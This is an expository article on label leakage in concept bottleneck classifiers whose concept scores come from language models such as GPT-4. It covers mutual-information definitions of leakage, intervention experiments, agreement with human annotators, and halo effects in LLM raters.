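# Task-label leakage in concept scores produced by language models

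## How language models score concepts for an interpretable classifier

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that first scores its input on a small set of named properties that a person can understand, called concepts, and then predicts an outcome from those scores alone. For a restaurant review, the concepts might be food quality, service and menu variety, and the outcome might be the number of stars the reviewer gave. Most neural networks predict the outcome directly from words or pixels, so their users have to guess which properties of the input mattered.

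In 2009, researchers built classifiers for faces and animals that made predictions from concept scores, but more accurate end-to-end networks soon overtook them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks and wrote it as ŷ = f(g(x)). One of its tasks was grading knee arthritis from an x-ray. The function g takes the x-ray x and returns ten concept scores, for bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space, calcification and so on, and f turns those scores into a grade of severity. Since f never receives the x-ray itself, the x-ray can affect the grade only through the ten scores.

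The annotator, g, can be a network, a language model or a person. It gives each concept a concept score, Ĉ, which can differ from the concept's true value, C. For example, a shadow on an X-ray may lead the annotator to give a score for a bone spur that is not there. The label predictor, f, is usually a simple linear model, and it predicts the task label, Y.

The design is attractive because a radiologist who doubts a grade can read the ten scores behind it, set the score for a bone spur that isn't there to zero, and watch the grade change. This depends on Ĉ staying close to C. Koh and colleagues note that if the concept scores are inaccurate, there is no reason to expect a meaningful result from changing them.

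Someone also has to supply the concept labels that g learns from. Radiologists had already assessed the concepts in the knee data, but most tasks have no such labels. From 2023 on, several groups used large language models, such as GPT-4, which follow written instructions and can score a concept from a description without being trained on that concept.

### The Text Bottleneck Model

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, built a classifier of this kind for text and called it the Text Bottleneck Model. GPT-4 is its annotator. GPT-4 also proposes the concepts, some of them flawed, by comparing training texts that the current classifier gets wrong. Each concept is a record with six parts, as in this example for product reviews:

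| Part | Content for "Build Quality" |
|---|---|
| Name | Build Quality |
| Description | The craftsmanship, durability and overall construction of a product |
| Question | Asks how the review describes the way the product is built |
| Possible responses | One of four: positive, negative, uncertain or not applicable |
| Response guide | Positive for mentions of sturdiness or good materials; negative for flimsiness or easy breakage; uncertain for vague or mixed remarks; not applicable if the review is silent on the matter |
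| Response mapping | Positive: +1; negative: −1; uncertain and not applicable: 0 |

The mapping is coarse, so a review that praises the design but complains about cheap plastic gets the same 0 as a review that never mentions construction.

To measure a concept, the system sends GPT-4 a prompt with the concept's record and a few texts. The measurement is zero-shot, meaning that GPT-4 receives no labelled examples of the concept, although a worked example for build quality shows the answer format. GPT-4 first copies out snippets from the text that could support each possible response, then weighs them against the response guide, and then chooses a response. A program converts the response into a number and records a 0 if the output is unreadable.

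Parts of the prompt direct GPT-4 to consider only the concept. The instructions tell it to ignore irrelevant information and avoid guessing. In the worked example, the concept is build quality, and the reviewer is very disappointed, is shocked at how poorly the product worked, and accuses the seller of deceptive advertising. The sample answer is "uncertain" because none of these complaints concerns build quality.

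The last component is the label predictor, which Ludan and colleagues call the prediction layer. For a numerical outcome such as a star rating it is a linear regression:

Ŷ = b + w₁Ĉ₁ + w₂Ĉ₂ + … + wₖĈₖ

Here b is a starting value and each w is the weight of one concept. When the outcome is a category, a logistic regression is used instead. Most of their experiments used 250 labelled texts to fit the weights, with at most 30 concepts. The regression is fitted to the scores Ĉ, not the true values C, so it will give weight to anything in the scores that correlates with the task label, whether or not the concept's name covers it.

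Ludan and colleagues follow one restaurant review through the whole system. On menu variety, GPT-4 picks out the snippet "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed" and responds "wide variety", which maps to +1. The review also scores +1 on customer recommendation, and −1 on both atmosphere and value for money. The weighted sum comes to 3 stars. The arithmetic looks like this, with invented weights that keep to the order of importance in their example (customer recommendation and food quality heavy, menu variety light) and with food quality set to 0 for the illustration:

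| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 3.0 |
| Customer recommendation | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Food quality | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Menu variety | +1 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Atmosphere | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Value for money | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Predicted rating | | | 3.1, or 3 stars |

The weights are the same for every review and describe how the classifier works in general. The scores and their snippets explain this one prediction, and someone who disagrees with it can point to the line that is wrong.

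### Querying the model each time, or training a substitute

The Text Bottleneck Model needs GPT-4 for every new review, and the number of calls grows with the number of concepts, which gets expensive. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate that labeling DBpedia, a standard topic-classification dataset, would take 266,560,000 calls, one for each of 476 concepts on each of 560,000 training texts. When they tried the approach with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, labeling 1,000 texts took 8.8 hours.

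It is cheaper to collect the language model's answers once, on the training texts, and train a smaller network to reproduce them. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this for film and restaurant reviews in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*. They gave ChatGPT three human-labelled examples, one positive, one negative and one unknown, and asked it how a given review rates a concept such as the acting. They combined the answers with a smaller set of human labels to train older, lighter language models such as BERT, which then score new reviews without ChatGPT.

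Sun and colleagues go further and use the large model only to propose the concepts, not to label the reviews. The training scores start from a sentence-embedding model, a small network that turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The score is how closely the review's list matches the concept's.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model marks a concept as present or absent in each image of a 25-image grid, and a concept layer learns from those marks. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of each label from the language model and accounts for it in training.

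The choice between querying the language model and training a smaller network to replace it affects the scores as well as the cost. If the system queries the language model on every input, the model's interpretation of a new review can directly affect that review's scores. A smaller network relies only on what it learned in training, but this can include the language model's mistakes where they follow a pattern the network can learn.

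Direct querying has become much cheaper since GPT-4, and people now use it. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, reads ten yes/no definitions together with the input and returns ten zeros and ones in a single call. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these scores. One task is to predict who will default on a home-equity loan, using credit reports written out as text. The definition with the largest weight is whether the applicant's revolving debt is above 40 on the report's scale, and another is whether the applicant has fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts. A loan officer can check such answers against the report in seconds. The definitions for classifying emotions in online comments require more judgement, for instance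 whether a question is rhetorical. Butler and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated annotator can undermine even a fully transparent label predictor, and they recommend checking the accuracy of the scores separately from that of the final prediction.

In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a language model answers yes/no questions about clinical notes, and its answers go directly to a label predictor for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous lung condition. In *AutoQual* (2025), Lan, Feng and colleagues used a language-model agent to find readable features of good product reviews. They report that the system runs on a platform with a billion users.

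### Hard and soft scores

Butler's zeros and ones are hard scores, as are the +1, 0 and −1 of the Text Bottleneck Model: they take a few fixed values. Soft scores are continuous, like the text similarities of Sun and colleagues. The same answer from a language model can yield either kind. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, put questions about patients to an open model, Flan-T5, with the clinical notes in the prompt. Their hard score is 1 if "yes" is the most probable next word and 0 otherwise. Their soft score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two answers:

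Ĉ = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20 for one patient, and 0.45 and 0.40 for another. Both patients get a hard score of 1, but their soft scores are 0.75 and 0.53.

McInerney and colleagues found that soft scores gave better predictions on all four tasks they tried, which they attribute to information about the model's confidence that hard scores discard. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, are more suspicious of the extra information. A person asked whether a bird has a gray breast will put down 0 if it doesn't. A soft annotator may put down 0.2 because the breast is blue or because the head is gray. The label predictor can use that 0.2 to distinguish species, but a reader of the score can't know what it stands for. Both accounts can be true of the same score, so better prediction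 does not by itself show that the added detail is about the concept.

### Interventions

Intervening means replacing a concept score by hand and rerunning the label predictor. For example, if GPT-4 misread an ironic remark and the restaurant's atmosphere was actually good, changing the atmosphere score in the table above from −1 to +1 raises the prediction from 3.1 to 3.9, or 4 stars. This shows how the classifier's prediction depends on the score, not how diners would respond to a better atmosphere.

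Accurate concept scores can substantially reduce the classifier's error. Koh and colleagues replaced predicted scores for the knee x-rays with the radiologists' values. Replacing two scores per image reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

That experiment simulated the human expert, but Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested the promise on 705 real people, who sorted either emails into legitimate and fraudulent or sparrows into two species. On the emails, people without help were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the classifier's verdict reached 81%, and those who also saw its concepts reached 83%, whether or not they could change them. The differences among the three assisted groups were not statistically significant. The concepts seemed to help when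 the classifier was wrong. People who could read but not edit them were then right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the verdict, a barely significant difference. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that people benefit when they find the task hard, recognise the concepts easily and use the controls.

Interventions can also make predictions worse. Koh and colleagues trained one version of their knee classifier with heavy emphasis on the final grade and little on the concepts, and replacing its concept scores with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse. The scores were still named after the ten clinical concepts, but the network had learned to make them useful for predicting the grade, and the label predictor had learned to rely on that.

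GPT-4 is not trained on the star ratings before it scores reviews for the Text Bottleneck Model, and the measurement prompt mentions neither the task nor its labels. This gives limited protection against leakage, because GPT-4 can often predict the ratings anyway. When Ludan and colleagues had it do so directly, from at most ten labelled examples, it had the lowest error of all the systems they compared on one of their two sets of restaurant reviews. The review text can also mention the task. In their sample prompt, a review to be scored on value for money opens with the writer undecided about how many stars to give. If GPT-4 already knows the answer to the task, that could affect its concept scores and the explanation that a person reads from them.

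## What counts as label leakage in a concept score

Label leakage is information about the task label in a concept score that the true value of the concept does not account for. Suppose the label is a restaurant review's star rating, and a delighted reviewer never mentions the menu, but GPT-4 gives menu variety a +1. The score probably reflects the reviewer's general delight, which also predicts the rating, so it contains leakage. If the same reviewer praises the food and GPT-4 gives food quality a +1, that score also predicts the rating, but it need not contain leakage, because people who enjoy the food tend to give more stars.

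A single review rarely shows where a score came from, so researchers define leakage over many inputs. Most use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

### Mutual information

Take a label that is "good" for half of the reviews and "bad" for the other half. Before seeing anything of a review, a person is as uncertain about its label as about a coin toss. Information theory counts that uncertainty, or entropy, as one bit. Seeing a concept score usually leaves less uncertainty, and the average reduction is the mutual information between the score and the label:

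I(Ĉ;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Ĉ)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y|Ĉ) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the score. For a yes/no score that errs equally often in both directions, the values are:

| How often the score matches the label | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 65% | 0.066 |
| 80% | 0.278 |
| 90% | 0.531 |
| 100% | 1 |

The information a score carries about the label rises slowly at first as the two agree more often. A score that matches the label 65% of the time carries about a fifteenth of a bit, which is small for one concept but can add up over many.

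### More information than the concept has

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare the score with the true concept. By their definition, label information has leaked into a score if the score reveals more about the label than the concept does:

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses the same inequality while arguing that some leakage is benign.

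The right-hand side accounts for real correlation between the concept and the label. If food quality matches the label for 80% of reviews, a flawless annotator's scores carry 0.278 bits about the label, the same as food quality itself, so the difference is zero. A concept that restates the task, such as overall satisfaction, doesn't count as leakage either, because its true value already reveals the label.

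Random error does not count as leakage either. If an annotator reports the true food quality 70% of the time and flips a coin otherwise, the scores are right 85% of the time but match the label for only 71% of reviews. They carry 0.131 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.278 for the true food quality. In general, if the annotator's mistakes have nothing to do with the label once the concept is fixed, the score can't carry more information about the label than the concept does. Annotation errors, including random ones, can still weaken or distort the relationships that researchers estimate from the annotations, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

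Not all systematic error is leakage. An annotator who slightly overrates every restaurant's food, by the same amount in good and bad reviews, makes a systematic error that reveals nothing about the label. Leakage requires errors that vary with the label among inputs with the same true concept value. Statisticians call such errors differential, and they are hard to correct afterwards. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reports a simulation of differential errors in which only two of the methods compared recovered the true effect of the misclassified variable.

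### Eleven concepts that say nothing about the label

A constructed example shows how much a small leak can affect accuracy. A classifier predicts a balanced yes/no label from eleven yes/no concepts. Each concept is true of half the inputs and is unrelated to the label and to the other concepts, so the true concepts alone cannot give better than 50% accuracy. For each concept separately, the annotator copies the label with probability 0.3 and otherwise answers truthfully.

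A score is right whenever the annotator answers truthfully. When the annotator copies the label instead, the score is right half the time, because the label agrees with the concept half the time. The score is therefore right with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. By the same reasoning, it matches the label with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A majority vote of the eleven scores predicts the label correctly when at least six of them match it, which happens 85% of the time.

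A real annotator can only copy its guess at the label. Suppose the annotator makes one guess per input, is right 90% of the time, and copies that guess. When the guess is wrong, all the copied answers are wrong, so the vote can't average out the error. The vote still reaches 78%.

| | True concepts | Annotator copies the label | Annotator copies one shared guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score matches its concept | 100% | 85% | 85% |
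| Score matches the label | 50% | 65% | 62% |
| Information about the label per score | 0 bits | 0.066 bits | 0.042 bits |
| Majority vote is right | 50% | 85% | 78% |

Someone who spot-checks these scores would find most of them correct. On average, 1.65 of the eleven scores are wrong per input (11 × 0.15). If an expert corrected those errors, the classifier's accuracy would fall to chance, because the errors were the only reason it did better than chance.

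### Information left over once the concept is known

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, start from a different question: what does the score add for someone who already has the true concept? For them, leakage is a positive value of the conditional mutual information:

I(Ĉ;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

In the eleven-concept example with the copied label, this comes to 0.169 bits per score, well above the 0.066 bits from the difference. The true concept by itself does not help predict the label, but comparing the score with it reveals the copying, because whenever the two disagree, the score must be the label.

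A score can also count as leakage under one definition but not the other. In another constructed case, food quality matches the label for 80% of reviews. The annotator copies the label with probability 0.3, flips a coin with probability 0.3 and reports the food quality truthfully with probability 0.4. The score then matches the label with probability 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.77, so it carries less information about the label (0.222 bits) than food quality does (0.278 bits). The difference is negative, so nothing has leaked under the definition based on that difference, even though the annotator copied the label for 30% of reviews.

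Among reviews where the food is truly good, the annotator marks it as good in 85% of those with a good label and 55% of those with a bad one. The true answer is the same in both groups, so the gap comes from the annotator copying the label. The conditional mutual information between the annotator's answer and the label, given the true answer, is 0.055 bits.

A standard identity links the two measures:

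I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) = I(Ĉ;Y|C) − I(C;Y|Ĉ)

The last term is the information about the label that the concept has and the score has lost. In this example the annotator added 0.055 bits of label information to the score and lost 0.111, for a difference of −0.056. Because the difference is a net figure, noise can hide a leak. Parisini and colleagues read a negative value as a sign of poor concept learning rather than leakage, but here it is a sign of both. The conditional measure is the better definition of leakage. The difference can still serve as a test, since a positive value proves leakage in the conditional sense, but a negative value doesn't rule it out.

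The conditional measure is harder to estimate when there are many concepts. Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and one from the true concepts and the scores. For each classifier, they average the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, then take the difference between the two averages. If the scores add nothing, the averages should be about equal. Makonnen and colleagues adjust the probabilities before subtracting because they have to be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time.

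Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage, and the estimates mostly fell as they reduced it. Some estimates were negative, although true conditional mutual information can't be. They attribute these to noise and the limits of the estimation. Small positive estimates could have the same causes.

### What the true value is

Both definitions assume that C is given, but it often isn't when a language model produces the scores. Someone has to decide what the true menu variety of a review is and how finely to record it.

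Suppose people label food quality as either good or bad, while a soft score gives 0.95 to "the best meal of my life" and 0.7 to "the food was good". Among reviews labeled good, the score still predicts the star rating. Both definitions can count this as leakage, although the extra detail is about the food. Much of the apparent leakage might disappear if people rated food on a five-point scale. Parisini and colleagues recommend a score that is no more expressive than the concept labels. That is sensible for a concept that is either present or absent, but for one that varies by degree, the problem may be that the labels are too coarse.

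Poor reference values for a concept can also hide leakage. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in a classifier that sorts news articles with pictures into categories. They had no human concept labels, so they used two other networks to score how closely each article and picture matched the concept's name, and treated those scores as the true values. Any label information in the scores is then counted as part of the concept, which makes the measured leakage too low.

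*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage as the amount by which the whole classifier's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor with access to the true concepts. This gives 35 percentage points for the eleven concepts and the copied label. For the food-quality annotator, it gives zero if food quality is the only concept, because the classifier's 77% accuracy is below the best predictor's 80%. This definition therefore misses the same kind of leakage as the difference does.

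In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) set a stricter standard, under which a score should reveal nothing about the input beyond the true concept. They point out that a network's internal representation of a concept could, in the worst case, encode the entire input and still predict the concept perfectly. Their condition would rule out a food-quality score that also reflects the length of the review, even if length had no bearing on the star rating. This is stricter than necessary for label leakage, but it has the advantage of not depending on which label someone later chooses to predict.

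### The leakage scores and what they predict

Parisini and colleagues turn the difference into a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, the concepts-task leakage score, or CTL:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

Dividing by the entropy of the label makes the result a share of everything there is to know about the label. The score for a whole classifier is the average over its concepts. A companion measure, the interconcept leakage score, or ICL, does the same for a pair of concepts:

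ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

It is positive when two scores carry more information about each other than the two true concepts do. The classifier's score is again an average, this time over pairs of concepts.

One can estimate these quantities for yes/no scores by counting how often each combination occurs. Soft scores rarely repeat exactly, so Parisini and colleagues use an estimator based on the distances between each data point and its three nearest neighbours.

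They then checked whether the scores predict what happens when an expert intervenes. They illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode that information in the score for tumour grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation in a way unrelated to the grade.

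To measure such damage, they replaced all of a classifier's concept scores with the true values and compared its accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. On eight datasets, six of them artificial, classifiers with higher CTL had larger shortfalls in accuracy. The correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 for images of skin lesions to 0.84 for one set of computer-drawn shapes, and was statistically significant on all eight datasets. For ICL, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five.

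Two classifiers for the computer-drawn shapes both had perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy. Replacing their concept scores with the true concept values left one classifier's task accuracy unchanged but lowered the other's by 67 percentage points. Concept accuracy depends only on whether a score is on the correct side of 0.5, while the second classifier had been using the scores' exact values to predict the task label.

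Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a similar effect when a vision-language model had labelled the concepts. The task was to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. A standard bottleneck was right 72% of the time, and correcting every concept reduced that to 54%. The researchers then gave the models back their own concept answers, rounded to yes or no, and accuracy dropped by a similar amount even though no answer had changed. Some of what the rounding removed may have been real uncertainty about the concepts, but a user reading the yes/no answers couldn't see any of it.

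These results come mainly from networks trained on the task, so applying them to language models requires care. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in classifiers with hard scores, but they had also trained those classifiers' concept detectors without the task label. A language model, by contrast, can often infer the label from the text. The eleven scores in the constructed example leak even though they are all hard.

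The averages can also mislead. With the copied label, the eleven concepts have a CTL of only 0.066, because the measure evaluates concepts one at a time while the label predictor combines them. The measure also misses leakage in any values it isn't computed from. In one popular design, the label predictor takes a long vector for each concept instead of the single probability displayed. Parisini and colleagues found that as they strengthened the concept training, leakage disappeared from the probabilities while the vectors contained more and more information about other concepts.

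### Leakage between concepts

A language model's score for service can reflect the quality of the food even if the model has not guessed the rating. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of entanglement between concepts from leakage about the label, and proposes a separate measure, called LEAK, for the latter. In its examples, which use photographs of celebrities, a score for a fringe is entangled with another concept if it changes with hair colour. Label leakage occurs when a score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team and so helps to predict the label "male".

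In practice, the two kinds of leakage often occur together, because scores that copy the label also resemble each other. In the eleven-concept example, the true concepts are unrelated, but any two scores agree 54.5% of the time, which gives an ICL of about 0.006. Moreau and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two kinds of leakage across the concepts of their news classifier, and the concepts it detected worst leaked the most about the label. For ICL, they divide by the entropies slightly differently from Parisini and colleagues, so the two papers' values are not directly comparable.

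If the service score partly reflects food quality, and good food earns stars, then the score will predict the stars better than service itself does. This would count as label leakage if we condition on service alone. If we condition on all the true concepts at once, as Makonnen and colleagues do, the extra predictive power disappears if food quality accounts for it. The service score is misleading to a reader of the explanation either way, but the remedies differ, because hiding the task from the annotator won't help if the annotator is confusing service with food.

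### Why agreement with people does not settle it

Researchers usually check a language model's concept scores by comparing them with human answers. Ludan and colleagues did this for the Text Bottleneck Model with volunteers from a graduate-level AI class of 98 students, taking the majority answer for each concept. For the median concept, GPT-4 gave exactly the same answer as the students 89.3% of the time on restaurant reviews and 54.9% of the time on fake news. The median correlation between the numerical scores was 0.814 for restaurant reviews and 0.317 for fake news.

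The fake-news result is a reason to be cautious about the scores in general, but it isn't evidence of leakage. Ludan and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to concepts that are hard to measure, such as fact checking, where GPT-4 declared that a text could be fact-checked even though the model had no outside source to consult. Errors like that may or may not correlate with the label.

The restaurant result shows that GPT-4 mostly understood the questions, but substantial leakage is still possible. Suppose, to simplify, that the answers are yes or no, the students are always right, and all of GPT-4's errors come from copying the label. For a concept unrelated to the label, half of the copied answers would be right by chance, so GPT-4 could copy the label 21% of the time and still agree with the students on 89.3% of reviews. A majority vote over eleven such concepts would recover the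 label 77% of the time.

Most restaurant concepts correlate with the rating, so agreement is an even weaker safeguard against leakage. If a concept matches the label for 80% of reviews, copying the label gives the wrong score for only one review in five. GPT-4 could copy the label for more than half of the reviews and still reach 89.3% agreement. There is no evidence that it copied that often, but we could not detect such copying from the agreement figure.

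Statisticians face the same limit when they use annotations in a regression. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that errors can bias the results even when more than 90% of the annotations are correct. The effect depends on which inputs the errors fall on. The random annotator described earlier and the annotator who copied the label for the eleven concepts are both right 85% of the time, but only the second one's scores leak the label.

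The students also read whole reviews, so they may have made the same mistake as GPT-4. If an enthusiastic review raised their opinion of a menu it never mentioned, they would agree with GPT-4 on the wrong answer. A more informative test would take reviews to which careful human raters gave the same menu-variety rating without seeing the overall verdict, and check whether GPT-4's scores still rise with the number of stars.

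## How an annotator's guess at the label shapes its concept answers

A language model asked to score the service in a restaurant review reads the whole review, including the parts about the food, the bill and whether the reviewer will come back. It can usually infer the star rating from these. The model can base its score on the description of the service if that description is clear. But when the review is vague about the service or doesn't mention it, the model still has to give a score, and the reviewer's overall verdict may be its best evidence.

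In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) describe annotation as next-word prediction from a single sequence that contains the instructions, the text and the answer options. The model therefore has no separate channel for evidence about the concept. They note that small changes to the sequence can flip a borderline answer. They also warn that if a researcher defines a concept loosely, the model may instead score a surface feature, such as fluent or promotional language. In a restaurant review, that feature could be enthusiasm.

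An example with invented numbers shows why the annotator's guess at the label affects borderline answers most. In it, the evidence about service is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the service was good, and a reviewer's delight adds 1.5 regardless of what the review says about service.

| What the review says about the service | Log-odds from that evidence | Probability of "good", ignoring the verdict | Probability of "good", with the verdict |
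|---|---|---|---|
| The waiter was rude | −4 | 2% | 8% |
| The waiter was slow but friendly | −0.5 | 38% | 73% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 82% |
| The staff were wonderful | +4 | 98% | 99.6% |

With a hard yes/no score, the verdict reverses the answer about the slow but friendly waiter and turns a toss-up into a "yes" for the uninformative review. The clear complaint and the clear praise keep their scores. A soft score changes in every row, and a label predictor can use even small changes. A general sense that the reviewer is happy has the same effect as a predicted star rating.

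### The halo effect in people

Psychologists call this kind of influence the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after examining army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings for different traits correlated more strongly and more evenly than he thought the traits themselves could.

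That argument depends on knowing how strongly the traits actually correlate. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem with an experiment, published as *The Halo Effect* (1977). Students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who had a foreign accent and acted warmly in one film and coldly in the other. Most who saw the warm film found the instructor's appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold film found them irritating. The students were unaware that their liking for the instructor had affected these ratings, and some believed instead that their opinions of these features had affected how much they liked the instructor.

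### Measuring halo in language models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, 2024) gave 20 language models pairs of management decisions that differed in a detail meant to trigger a bias. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random answers would average about 0. On the test for the halo effect, all 20 models scored above zero, with an average of 0.34. These models are now at least two years old.

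Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times, and each time it gave five scores in a single call, one for each competency the exam assesses. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

Correlating the five scores directly would not reveal halo. A student who writes well tends to do well on several competencies, so even a flawless rater's scores would correlate. The raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the language models, and the human scores for the same essays correlated at 0.64. Such figures also don't show which score influenced the other. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that language models' style scores for chatbot answers correlated perfectly with their overall scores. The overall impression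 may have raised the style scores, but the models may equally have based their overall scores on style, which is the paper's interpretation.

Sunkavalli therefore removed the part of each score that the essay's general quality explains. The method, many-facet Rasch measurement, describes the odds that a rater gives score k instead of the next score down:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − S − D − R − Fₖ

Here B is the essay's quality, S the rater's severity, D the competency's difficulty, R an adjustment for the repetition, and Fₖ the difficulty of reaching score k. The fitted formula gives an expected score for every combination of essay, rater and competency. The standardized residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the spread that the formula predicts.

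Suppose the formula predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and a rater gives 160 for both, so both residuals are positive. If a rater's residuals for grammar and argument rise and fall together from essay to essay, the rater is probably letting an overall impression of each essay influence its separate scores. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals over the ten pairs of competencies. A value of zero means that overscoring an essay's grammar doesn't predict overscoring its argument.

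The average residual halo of the 12 models was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for the trained human raters of two sets of English essays. The models looked clearly worse than the raters of one set, who showed almost no residual halo (0.00 to 0.07), and about the same as the raters of the other, who showed 0.26. The models' average exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by 0.116, slightly more than the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had fixed in advance.

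This comparison did not hold up when the language models scored the same English essays on the same traits as the people:

| | Language models | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| English essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people on either set. Sunkavalli treats this check as replacing the original comparison and considers it unresolved whether models show more halo than trained raters.

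The human figures rose sharply between the two analyses although the ratings came from the same people. This is probably because the formula estimates an essay's quality from all of its raters together, so an impression they all share counts as quality, and an impression that only some of them hold counts as halo. The second analysis added language models, which outnumbered the people, so the people's shared impressions then counted as halo. This seriously limits the use of residual halo for detecting label leakage. If every language model detects that a review is delighted and raises the review's service score for that reason, residual halo could be close to zero even though the label strongly affects the scores.

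### Scoring concepts together or one at a time

When a model returns many scores in one call, its input for each score includes the earlier ones. To see how much this contributes to halo, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score essays again with a separate call for each competency. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. This test was not part of the registered plan, but it is good evidence that asking for many scores at once increases halo. The remaining 0.16 can't come from other answers in the same call, but it may come from the model's impression of the essay or from real patterns in students' abilities that the formula misses.

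Answers can also affect each other independently of any overall verdict. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers at Peking University and Tencent had models grade chatbot responses against lists of criteria, either one criterion at a time or all together. On medical conversations, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of the criteria, but its verdicts on every criterion matched in only 36% of the conversations. Chance does not explain the differences between the two methods, because repeating an identical request changed at most 2% of verdicts.

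Scores changed more when the prompt listed more criteria. For answers to scientific questions, which the models scored from 0 to 4, the average change in a criterion's score rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such scoring methods, likewise warns that each added criterion creates more ways for the criteria to interfere with one another.

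Halo should pull scores towards a common verdict, but this interference did not always do so. In one case, grading the criteria together raised a response's score for comprehension from 3 to 4 and lowered its score for factual support from 3 to 2. The Peking and Tencent researchers also examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, in ten examples. On average, 17% of the attention during the model's analysis of the second criterion went to what it had just written about the first. The concepts in a concept bottleneck that gets its thirty scores from one call could therefore be entangled even if the model never guessed the label.

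Separate calls do not reliably make scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared separate calls with scoring the whole list at once, using three models and nine collections of texts with human ratings. Only four of the 27 differences in accuracy were clear. Scoring the whole list at once raised accuracy for two models on essays by language learners, by about 6 percentage points each, and lowered it for one model by 5.3 points and for another by 4.5 on two other collections. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the gains on the essays remained significant. Accuracy here means agreement with human raters, who may also show a halo effect, so accuracy can rise even when the halo effect in a model's scores grows.

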